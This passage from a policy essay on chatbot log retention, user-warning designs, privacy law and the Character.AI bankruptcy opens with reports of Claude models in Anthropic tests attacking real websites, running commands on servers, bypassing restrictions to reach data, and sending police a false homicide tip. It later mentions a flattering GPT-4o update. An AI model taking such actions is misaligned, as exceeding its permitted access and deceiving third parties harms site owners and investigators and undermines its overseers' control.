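Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that none of the organisations concerned had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them. It had notified them all by September. Reaching two million former users is likely to be much harder than reaching a handful of organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported less serious behaviour on real websites. In some cases Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

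One case involved the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The instructions had ruled out logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

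Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, or on 8 October by its own account. Counting to the earlier date, the delay, which the police called "unacceptable", was 81 days. For the first 72 of those days, Anthropic didn't know there was anything to report. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents could have saved at most nine days, whereas searching the logs earlier could have saved more than two months.

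Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that after Anthropic told the police about the tip, they found it marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police's records therefore showed that the tip had done little damage. The police could not have traced it to Anthropic from the form, because the model had left the name and contact fields blank, but Anthropic's log showed where it came from.

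Keeping the logs also let Anthropic correct its July explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. For its September assessment, it reran the models from different points in the transcripts, with the evidence altered, and concluded that they had tended to disregard signs that their surroundings were real. This required both the transcripts and working copies of the models, one of which Anthropic had never released.

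These were mostly transcripts of the company's own tests and training, so Anthropic could search them without reading millions of customers' private conversations. They were also kept long enough to be found. A 30-day deletion rule would have erased the January transcript about six months before anyone found it, and the Philadelphia one about six weeks before.

### What storage costs

Text is cheap to store. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and each produces 8 kilobytes of text a day, counting both sides of the conversation. That is roughly 1,300 words. Over a year:

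8,000 bytes × 1,000,000,000 users × 365 days = 2.92 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This is about 2.92 million gigabytes. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing it for a year costs about $700,000, or less than a tenth of a cent per user. If the company keeps every conversation for ten years, it eventually holds ten years' worth and pays about $7 million a year. Backup copies would multiply these costs, and compression would reduce them.

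The other records cost far less. An exposure record might need 50 bytes per user per day for an account code, a version label and the minutes of use. A billion users would generate 18 terabytes a year, which would cost about $4,400 a year to store. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes and would cost $480 a year to store. A developer can't reasonably claim that keeping a list of who used which version, or a copy of the version itself, was too expensive.

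Audio recordings and agent records take up much more space than typed chats. Compressed speech takes about 180 kilobytes a minute, so if 100 million of the users talked to the chatbot for ten minutes a day, their recordings would fill about 66 petabytes a year and cost nearly $16 million a year to store. The company could keep transcripts instead. A transcript of one day's speech would be about the size of a day's typed chat, but it would lose the tone of voice. An agent that browses websites and runs programs leaves a record of every step, and a 5-megabyte record takes up as much space as 20 months of one person's typed conversations.

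Noori and colleagues expect full medical logging with MedLog to produce gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day. At one terabyte a day and the same price, storing a year of records would cost a single hospital about $88,000 a year, an eighth of the cost for the billion chatbot users. To reduce storage, Noori and colleagues propose sampling detailed records and keeping them for less time.

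### What costs more than storage

Most of the cost of keeping conversations comes from protecting and using them. The figures below are invented to illustrate how the costs compare.

**Security.** A large archive of private conversations is worth stealing. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a breach that costs the company $10 per user, the expected cost for a billion users is $10 million a year, about 14 times the cost of storing one year's text. This excludes the harm to users. The longer the company keeps conversations, the more of them a breach would expose.

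**Search.** If all two million accounts had used the March version every day for 90 days, their text would fill 1.4 terabytes and cost about $350 a year to store. It would contain about 360 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. Having a model read all of it at $0.30 per million tokens would cost $108,000. A cheap first pass could cut that to about $2,000 if, like Anthropic's, it left only about 2% of the transcripts for closer review.

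Staff would then have to check the results. Suppose the search finds 95% of the 4,000 people who received dangerous advice, and wrongly picks out 1% of everyone else. It would produce 3,800 correct matches and about 20,000 wrong ones. Checking them at five minutes each would take nearly 2,000 hours, and staff would have to read thousands of conversations that had nothing to do with the danger.

A court can order a company to preserve users' conversations or hand them over, and lawyers have to review what the company discloses. In 2025, a court order in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted. VentureBeat quoted angry users, along with the software engineer Simon Willison, who predicted that paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order did not affect. A company could therefore lose revenue as well as pay lawyers.

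A user's request to delete a conversation becomes harder to handle with each additional copy and each legal exception. Staff need systems that can find the conversation in the main database, the backups, the search index and any set of flagged chats. They also need to recognise when a legal duty overrides the request.

**Replies.** A message to two million people will bring questions, complaints and some pleas for help. If 5% reply and staff spend 15 minutes on each reply, the work will take 25,000 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs $1 million, or $0.50 for every person contacted. Some replies would need a clinician, who costs more. The company pays for this only if it sends a warning, but it can't avoid the expense by storing less about its users.

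Exposure records take less work to use, because nobody has to search through conversations or check what a model said. They still need protection, since even the fact that someone used a companion app can be embarrassing.

### Small firms

A small app with 2,000 users would need about 37 megabytes a year for its exposure records, which would fit on a phone. It would have more difficulty paying for engineering and legal advice. These costs are fixed, like those of sending a warning, so they are much higher per user for a small company.

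A law could reduce this burden by requiring less of small deployers without exempting them. The developer could supply the version label automatically, along with a standard notice to send if something goes wrong. The small firm would only have to store the label with each user's dates of use and a working address. It shouldn't have to keep conversation logs, which it would probably protect less well than a large company would.

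Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because they may serve especially vulnerable people. A companion app with 2,000 lonely users could do more harm than an office assistant with two million. Small firms are also more likely to close before anyone discovers a slow harm. Hospitals must have a funded plan for passing on their blood records if they close. AI firms could meet a similar rule much more easily if they had to pass on a 37-megabyte list rather than an archive of private conversations.

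## What long retention does to privacy

Storing every conversation for ten years would cost a large chatbot company less than a cent per user per year, so the serious objection to doing it is privacy. The argument has four premises:

1. Conversation logs reveal an unusual amount about people.
2. People speak less freely when they know that someone is recording them.
3. Most users will never need a warning.
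4. Once logs exist, companies, courts and buyers use them in ways the users never agreed to.

If these points hold, companies should not store everyone's conversations just in case a harm is discovered years later. The argument against keeping exposure records is much weaker, because they don't include anything people said.

### What a log reveals

Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI's customers typically spend two hours a day on the app. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) describes chats about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some with characters posing as therapists or doctors.

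Removing names gives limited protection. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters from The New York Times soon identified one of them as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname. Language models have since made this kind of inference much easier. In 2023 researchers at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer facts such as their location, age and income. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time.

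Even the best arguments for long retention don't justify a ten-year archive of chats that users have deleted. One is that most chats are dull. OpenAI and academic researchers found in 2025 that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, with health questions counted separately. But users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by then, so 1.9% is roughly 340 million a week. The other argument is that email providers already hold material just as private, which is a fair comparison for chats that users choose to keep but not for those they have deleted.

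### Whether people hold back

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied Wikipedia's traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Views of articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly and kept declining. Reading those articles was legal, so the most likely explanation is that people were afraid of how reading them would look.

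There is less direct evidence about chatbots. In a 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California, 239 people talked to an on-screen interviewer. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person was controlling it. The researchers filmed both groups, so the thought of a human listener may matter more than being recorded.

ChatGPT kept growing in 2025 while a court was making OpenAI keep deleted chats, which suggests that retention does not drive many people away. That growth doesn't show whether users became more guarded. Some may speak freely only because they have been misled. According to Smalley, a Character.AI chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space to share openly" when asked about privacy. If an accurate answer would have silenced some users, those who lost out would mainly be people with something they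 are afraid to tell anyone else.

### How few people need a warning

In the running example, 4,000 of the two million account holders, or one in 500, got dangerous advice about medicines. That ratio understates how much data the company would keep for each person affected, because it covers only the harmful version. If the company released 100 such versions over ten years and only one was harmful, it would have stored 50,000 sets of conversations for each person who got the dangerous advice.

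Keeping safety records can look wasteful because most are never used, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. Very few hospital transfusion records lead to a lookback, but each contains little more than a unit number and the patient's identity. A record that will almost certainly never be needed should reveal as little as possible, which is a reason to keep exposure records rather than logs.

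### What European law allows

One reply to the fourth premise is that the law can forbid the other uses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) tries to do this with three rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Exception that might help with follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | A company must state a specific purpose when it collects personal data, and not use the data for an incompatible one | Research and statistics, with safeguards |
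| Storage limitation | It must delete or anonymise the data once the purpose no longer requires them | Longer storage solely for research, statistics or public archives |
| Right to erasure | It must delete data on request in certain cases, such as when someone withdraws the consent it relied on | A legal duty to keep the data, research that deletion would seriously impair, or legal claims |

The possibility that a product may one day prove harmful is a weak reason for an exception, because it always applies to every product and would justify keeping everything about everyone forever. It also fails the test of necessity, since a company can warn all the users of a version without keeping their conversations. Keeping chats about health or sex is even harder to justify, because the GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless one of a short list of conditions applies.

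Courts read the storage rule strictly. In 2018 Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied customers' details into a test database to fix a fault, then forgot to delete the copy. About 18 months later an ethical hacker gained access to the details of some 322,000 people. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a company may not keep such a database for longer than it needs for the tests.

The research exception would fit a real study with a question, a protocol and limits on access, such as the volunteer sample suggested earlier. It would not cover an archive merely relabelled as research. The exception for legal duties is more promising for exposure records, but the duty has to come from EU or national law, so a company's own policy or an American court order doesn't count.

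The courts also limit what legislators can require. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records did not include what people said, but the Court objected that the law covered people with no connection to crime. A compulsory exposure record for every chatbot user could meet a similar objection. In 2024, however, the Court accepted that a state may require providers to keep everyone's internet addresses, if they store them separately from other data so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about people's private lives. By analogy, a law requiring a short record of versions and dates has a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, but one requiring ten years of conversations would probably fail.

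### American rules and children's data

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California requires larger businesses to tell people how long they will keep each kind of personal information, and forbids them to keep it longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. Residents can ask a business to delete their information, but it can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the information to meet a legal duty. Maryland goes further for sensitive data, which a company may collect only if strictly necessary for a product the person has requested.

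Children get more protection, but only below certain ages. A federal rule requires online services to get a parent's verified permission before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is directed at children or knows the user is that young. Amendments made in 2025 also forbid keeping that information indefinitely. California requires businesses to get opt-in consent before selling the data of anyone under 16, and a parent must give that consent for children under 13.

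The California law has an important gap. When someone takes control of a business in a merger or bankruptcy, the transfer of its data to them does not count as a sale, provided the new owner uses the data consistently with the law.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement, and they feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall would delete the evidence.

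The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. A large company with an exempt contract could therefore still have its data deleted, but someone who had used the free version during a crisis could not. Judge Wang refused to let one user join the case to object, and in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her retention order.

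In October 2025 she approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to keep conversations deleted after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, along with data from accounts that the news organisations had flagged. It said that only a small legal and security team could use the archive, and only to meet its legal obligations. The archive probably includes deleted chats from late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. Those chats could be valuable to anyone studying delusional spirals, but OpenAI did not keep them for that purpose.

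The second dispute was over disclosure. The news organisations had asked for 120 million conversations and settled for a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant results, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026. He gave some weight to the users' privacy, but noted that they had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. The copyright claims were still undecided then.

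What happened to AOL's users shows why removing names may not be enough, though AOL released its data publicly and these logs went to lawyers and experts bound by a confidentiality order. Courts also need evidence, including in lawsuits brought by people harmed by a chatbot. The California judge in the Tumbler Ridge case used the same kind of power to release most of the shooter's chats. Users therefore can't assume that an AI company's promise to delete their logs will hold once the company is in court, and those logs may matter in disputes they have never heard of.

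### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about litigation. He told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, at least two million of them children.

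The company filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business handle its debts under court supervision. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Disney had offered $20 million to license some of the technology without user data, but the conversations would go to whoever bought the app.

Character.AI argued that its privacy policy allowed this, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". Smalley reports that the company revised the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The policy permitted transfers if the company was sold, but the Illinois Attorney General points out that it also told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary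 consideration".

American bankruptcy law lets a company sell personal information even if its own policy forbids the transfer, but only after the appointment of a *consumer privacy ombudsman*, an independent adviser to the court. The judge must then weigh the circumstances and find no showing that the sale would break other laws. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, Judge Brendan Shannon only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman at the end of October, but he later ordered the appointment. A notice of 18 November named Lucy Thomson (Jones, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, 2026). *Keeping Kids Safe* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) describes her as a data privacy expert.

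### The $10 million contract

On 14 November Character.AI chose a one-day-old company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, as the opening bidder for the app. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on certain liabilities, and would collect $350,000 if it lost to another bidder. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge approved the bid as a starting point on condition that the backer be named, and it was the investment firm Octave Advisors.

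Character.AI's signed sale contract treated users mainly as a source of legal risk. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without new consent from users and freeing the buyer from liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed. Character.AI's promises in the contract about consent, age checks and minors expired at closing, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after that.

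A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale in late November. By their count, it covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Each history was linked to a profile, an internet address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. The buyer would have received labels the company had created to identify people in danger, along with the chats that prompted them.

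The attorneys general complained that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data. They also alleged that Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures that it had not shared with the court, the states or users. If so, the company was able to organise what it knew about possible harm for bidders but had not done so for users. The coalition asked the judge to reject the terms and exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

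### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a much higher bid. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million.

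The company announced that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any data associated with them, to the buyer. It would transfer adults' chats so that those users could keep using their accounts, and it denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". Both deals still need approval from Judge Shannon, who is due to hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026. The company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

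The company's argument about continuity has some merit, because many users would be upset to lose their characters and a new owner who runs the app can at least write to them. The chats also may not account for most of the price, since the buyer gets the brand, the app and the models too. Even if the buyer paid only for data, the bid would be about $1.70 for each of the roughly 19 million adult US accounts.

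Still, the fourth premise has held up well. Users' conversations with a character became part of an estate that the company has to turn into money for its creditors. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*. That is too strong, because the ombudsman and the states' objections preceded the exclusion of minors and probably had some effect. But those safeguards came after the logs existed, and a judge will decide how much they protect users.

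The closest precedent suggests that the judge may not require customers to consent again. The genetic testing company 23andMe had about 13 million customers when it went through bankruptcy in 2025, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *In re 23andMe Holding Co*. The buyer was a non-profit led by one of the company's founders. The ombudsman and several states wanted customers to opt in before the buyer received their data, but Midpage, a legal research service, reports that the court did not read the states' genetic privacy laws as requiring it. Character.AI's buyer has no such history with the customers, which gives the judge a reason to be stricter.

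### What deletion would destroy

Keeping children's chats from the buyer protects the children's privacy, but the announcement doesn't mention what will happen to those chats. If the old company deletes them along with the account records, it will remove the most direct way to find children the app harmed.

Children are the users researchers are most likely to need to find. Kentucky's Attorney General alleges in a complaint that minors encountered violence, sexual assault and self-harm in their Character.AI chats without their parents' knowledge. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s only in November 2025, so a harm that takes three years to appear might not surface in these users until 2028. By then, a researcher could have strong evidence that a particular version was harmful but no way to learn which children had used it.

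The models could also be destroyed. Jones argues that deleting minors' chats is not enough, because a model may retain personal information from its training and the company keeps the commercial benefit. He points to cases in which the Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data, including a case over a weight-loss app for children. The attorneys general cited the same cases. Destroying Character.AI's models might be a just penalty, but it would also stop anyone from testing how those models responded to a suicidal 14-year-old. A court could avoid this conflict by barring all commercial use and leaving one sealed copy with an independent custodian.

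Which chats are excluded also depends on what "under-18" means. The company excludes the accounts of under-18 users, which most naturally means people who are under 18 now, while the states' filing refers to chats "created when they were minors". A user who was 16 in 2024 is an adult today, so her teenage conversations might go to the buyer under the company's wording but not under the states'. The conversations of any child who gave a false date of birth might also go to the buyer.

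### Who would write to former users

Suppose the sale goes through, and in 2029 researchers link one of the app's 2024 models to lasting harm. Smirks and Pangs would have the adult accounts, but it sought protection in its contract from liability for anything that happened before it took over. It would have little to gain from announcing that the product it bought had injured people. The old company would have no product and probably no staff. The state investigators know about the app's dangers but may not have a list of its users, and Disney's licence doesn't include one.

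An earlier bankruptcy gives a buyer some reason to care. In 2009, General Motors sold its business to a new company of the same name, free and clear of most claims. Five years later, the new company recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that the old one had known about, or should have. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the sale could not block certain claims by owners of those cars, because nobody had told them about the defect in time to object to the sale. The court observed that the old company could have found many of them, since federal law requires carmakers to keep records of first owners. AI companies have no equivalent rule, so a future court might find that a chatbot's former users were impossible to identify.

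Bankruptcy law can also provide for people who don't yet know they are injured. When asbestos makers go bankrupt, a court can appoint someone to represent future victims and set up a trust to pay them as they fall ill, sometimes decades later. Congress wrote those rules for asbestos, which was already widely accepted to be deadly. A chatbot company's creditors would object to reserving millions of dollars for harms that may not exist.

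They would have less reason to object to preserving a list. At the storage prices used earlier, keeping a year of exposure records for 21 million daily users would cost under $100. At $0.50 each for handling replies, writing to all of them could cost about $10 million, as much as the original bid. A judge could order the company to give a custodian the list and addresses, with money for basic security, before it deletes anything. The cost of a warning could be argued over later, if one is ever needed. This would not help people whose addresses have changed, and it would still create a list of people who had used a companion app, including children.

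### A boy who was 13

Letting users decide how long a company keeps their data may not protect their privacy, especially if they decide when they are young. If a boy told a companion chatbot about his self-harm when he was 13, the company could still have that conversation now that he is 19 because of a choice he made as a child.

At 13 he was just too old for the American rule that requires a parent's permission. His own consent would have been enough in Sweden, where the minimum age is 13, but not in Germany, where it is 16. He probably agreed by accepting the terms when he installed the app. According to a June 2026 opinion in a federal appeals case about a Texas app-store law, published by FindLaw, any minor who downloads an app must accept its terms, including those on how it uses the minor's data. But American contract law generally lets people cancel agreements they made as children,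 so the company can't rely on his acceptance much.

A parent's consent would be better informed than a child's, but it might not serve the child. A mother who agrees to ten years of storage can't know what her son will tell a chatbot, and he may turn to it because he doesn't want her to know. If the company later sends a warning to her address, she may see it before he does.

An adult would have had some of the same difficulties. Nobody can give informed consent to the discovery of an unknown harm, or to a buyer that doesn't exist yet. Character.AI's users had agreed to a policy that the company rewrote while it looked for a buyer.

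At 19 he might find the chats humiliating and want them deleted. The GDPR supports him, because its preamble recognises that people should be able to erase data if they agreed to its use as children, without fully understanding the risks. But he may also want to sue, or to understand what happened to him, and those chats may be his best evidence. Many US states pause the time limit for a child's injury claim until the child turns 18. In California he would then normally have two years, so he could need the evidence until he was 20. Deleting children's data sooner than adults' would protect their privacy, but it could also destroy evidence they may need for longer.

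Consent alone therefore can't decide what a company may keep, and different records need different rules. A hospital records which unit of blood a patient received without asking permission, and a law could treat a short exposure record the same way, with a fixed expiry date and a ban on selling it. His present wishes about the conversations should count for more than what he or his mother accepted six years ago. The company could delete a child's chats by default, after offering a copy that only he can open. If he asks for deletion himself, the company should first warn him that he may be erasing the only evidence of what the chatbot told him when he was 13.

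## Reaching users while storing less about them

A company can delete what users said to its chatbot and still warn them years later, as long as something connects each user to the version they used. That connection can be in the company's files, with an outside body or on the user's own phone. The six designs below borrow mainly from medical implants, product recalls, social media and the Covid pandemic, and none works for everyone.

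### A thin exposure record

When someone opens an account, the company generates a random code (a *pseudonymous identifier*) and stores it with their email address in a contact file. A separate exposure file lists only the code, the version the person used, and the first and last dates they used it. If a regulator or court authorises a warning about the March version, the staff who keep the exposure file pull out the codes of people who used it. Other staff look up the email addresses for those codes, send the warning, and delete the list that combines codes and addresses.

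Two dates reveal much less than a daily log. If a log showed someone using a companion app every night except for one week in April, anyone who knew she was in hospital that week might recognise her. The two dates don't separate light users from heavy ones, though, so the company could add a rough total, such as "under 10 hours" or "over 100 hours".

Addresses go out of date, and a company may not notice until it needs them. eCFR's *Medical Device Tracking Requirements* (1993) requires American makers of tracked medical devices to audit their records every six months for the first three years and yearly after that, and to note why any information is missing. An AI company could similarly email a small random sample of former users each year and count how many messages bounce.

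The main weakness is that one company holds both files and can join them. A thief, a court or a buyer might also get both. People who delete their accounts may also reasonably expect their addresses to be deleted too. The American rule that lets patients stay off a device maker's list suits chatbots better than the rule for Germany's implant register, which allows no objections because its data must be complete. If a user refuses, the company can delete the address and keep the code, so its count of the version's users stays complete and only that person misses any warning.

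### A trustee that outlives the company

The German register keeps patients' insurance numbers and medical details in separate institutions. *Implant Register* (2024), a leaflet from the health ministry (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit), says that hospitals report each operation involving certain implants, starting with breast implants. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health institute, receives the patient's health insurance number and replaces it with a pseudonym. The registry at the ministry receives the pseudonym, the medical details and the implant's serial number, and neither institution holds the patient's name or address.

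If an implant proves dangerous, the Robert Koch Institute can identify the patient, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The institute also acts as a trustee for other medical data networks, according to its *VIG Trusted Third Party for Implant Register and Health Data* (2022), so one trustee can serve many registers.

For a chatbot, the trustee would issue each user a code and keep it with their email address. The company would keep the code with the version they used and the dates they used it. Once a user closed their account, the company would delete the address and could no longer tell whose code it was. To warn people who had used the March version, say, the company would send their codes to the trustee, which would email them.

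If the company closes, someone else has to take over the exposure file, or the trustee will have millions of addresses and no record of who used what. Under US medical device law, a manufacturer that goes out of business must give the FDA a complete set of its tracking records, and anyone who acquires the right to make the device takes over the tracking. Under a similar rule, the buyer of Character.AI's app would inherit a duty to the app's former users along with their accounts. A related rule, eCFR's *If I go out of business, what must I do?*, gives a manufacturer that is monitoring a device for the FDA 30 days after deciding to close to say who will keep the records.

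A German keeps the same insurance number for life, so the authorities have a good chance of finding a patient decades later, whereas an email address may last only until its owner changes provider. A trustee for the whole industry would also be an attractive target, because its list could show who had used a companion app. The trustee would need money long after some of the companies had gone out of business, so companies would have to pay in advance.

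### A list that people choose to join

A company could instead ask users whether they want safety notices and keep addresses only for those who say yes. This is the least intrusive way to keep addresses, but experience with product recalls suggests that few users may sign up. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2016) found that on average only 13% of customers registered infant products that came with a registration card. Even that figure may be too high, because only 16 of the 37 companies it surveyed responded.

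If 13% of owners were on a list and the rest saw only a press release, the overall recall rate would be about 12%, based on the rates mentioned earlier (50% with direct notice and 6% without). That is roughly double the rate with a press release alone, but most owners would still do nothing.

A chatbot company could probably get more than 13% of its users to join, because it can ask during sign-up and users don't have to mail a card. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) lists similar suggestions for shops, such as asking at the checkout or offering an incentive. The company should ask about safety notices separately from marketing, and make clear that the notices can continue after the account closes.

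Relying on volunteers also misstates how common a harm is. In the running example, one in 500 users of the March version got dangerous advice about medicines. Suppose 13% of users join the list, but the people who got that advice are twice as likely to join because they worry more about their health. Then about one in 250 people on the list got the advice, and the version looks twice as dangerous as it was. If isolated people are less likely to join, the list will understate how common loneliness is and miss many of the people who most need to hear about the harm.

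### An alert from the user's own device

Covid contact-tracing apps showed that a phone can warn its owner without anyone else knowing. Phones with the app broadcast random codes over Bluetooth, changed them every few minutes and stored the codes they received for about two weeks. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the system published the codes her phone had used. Every other phone downloaded the list and did its own check against the codes it had stored, so no central body learned who had met whom. The phone showed an alert if its owner had spent long enough near the user who tested positive.

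*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) studied the app's first year. The app soon had about 13.5 million active users, 29% of those old enough to use it. That rose to a peak of 18 million (38%), apparently because people had to record their visits to some venues and the app made this easy. Users reported about 2.1 million positive tests, which led to 7 million alerts. Kendall and colleagues estimate that the alerts prevented about a million infections (plausible range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000). These estimates depend on assumptions about how much people changed their behaviour after an alert.

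Other countries did less well. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* concludes that weak adoption reduced the app's effect. *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* notes that uptake in many countries was lower than expected, although earlier surveys had suggested strong public support.

A chatbot app could use the same method by keeping a history of versions and dates on the phone, perhaps with the conversations. A regulator would publish a description of the hazard, such as "this version, March to May, produced advice that it was safe to stop a prescribed medicine". Each phone would download the description, check its own history and alert the owner of any match. A small model on the phone could search any saved conversations, so the alert would go mainly to the 4,000 people who got the dangerous advice, and the company would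 not have to read anyone's chats. A digital signature would let phones reject fake hazard notices.

A chatbot alert would be easier in one respect, because it needs only one phone and the company can build the feature into an app that people already have. A Covid alert needed both people to have the app. If 29% had it and people mixed at random, both would have had it in only about 8% of encounters. The infected person then had to consent, and only 40% to 55% did.

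Keeping the history long enough is a bigger problem. The Covid apps had to store two weeks of history, whereas someone who used the March version would need at least three years. Many people will have replaced their phones or removed the app by then. An encrypted backup would preserve the history when someone changes phones. For the history to survive removal of the app, the phone's operating system would have to keep it, much as Apple and Google provided the platform for the Covid alerts. A partner or parent who picks up the phone could also see the user's history.

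Too many alerts can lead people to ignore them. In late 2020 only 5% to 7% of people who got a Covid alert later reported a positive test, though some infected people never took one. Kendall and colleagues suggest that the large number of alerts in summer 2021, which the press called the "pingdemic", may have led some users to delete the app. They also had only limited, anonymised data, which made the app's effects harder to measure. A regulator that warned chatbot users through their phones would have the same difficulty finding out how many people it had reached.

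### A public notice with a self-check

Facebook and Twitter had to decide what to tell people who had unknowingly interacted with accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation. Facebook's *Continuing Transparency on Russian Activity* (2017) announced a tool that would show users which of the agency's pages they had liked or followed between January 2015 and August 2017. The Washington Times (2017) reported that users had to log in and find the tool in the Help Center, and that as many as 140 million account holders had seen the agency's material. The tool did not show which posts or advertisements a user had seen, as Good Morning America pointed out, so most of those account holders could not have learned much from it.

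Twitter (2018) first announced that it was emailing 677,775 Americans who had followed the accounts or liked or shared their posts. Two days later, it had widened the criteria and notified about 1.4 million people. It could email only people with an active address, and it left out those who had only seen the posts.

A self-check for chatbots could be a public table of products, dates and known hazards. Signed-in users could get an exact answer from their accounts, and everyone else could look up the month when they used the product. The company would not have to store anything about the people who looked, but those without accounts would have to hear about the table and remember roughly when they had used the chatbot. If the company was testing several versions at once, they could learn only that they might have used the harmful one. Printing the version label on every saved or exported conversation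 would help people who had kept a copy.

### A sample that agrees to close follow-up

The volunteers suggested earlier, who would let researchers check their health for a set number of years, could also share their conversations with the researchers. The company would then keep detailed records on a few thousand people and very little on anyone else. If the researchers found a danger, the company would warn everyone else using one of the other designs.

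This can be efficient when the danger is visible in the conversations. By the rule of three, a random sample of 1,500 of the March version's users would have a 95% chance of including at least one who got the dangerous advice. If one in 20 of the people who got it fell ill, researchers waiting for an illness would need 30,000 participants for the same chance of seeing one. For loneliness, there may be no bad answer to find, so the study would need the larger sample and the health questions.

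Anthropic already runs interview studies that partly resemble this. Their privacy notice says that Anthropic may combine participants' answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, compare their answers across studies and email them the findings. The studies ask about people's views and do not check their health.

People who let researchers read their chats will differ from those who refuse, and may avoid embarrassing subjects. Anthropic (2026) describes a related problem with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that leans towards casual and creative use. Some research questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on ordinary Claude conversations. A company could reduce the bias by inviting users at random and comparing participants' use of the chatbot with everyone else's.

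### What aggregate analysis can find

That comparison requires a way to study everyone's conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic built for this and now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
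2. The software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
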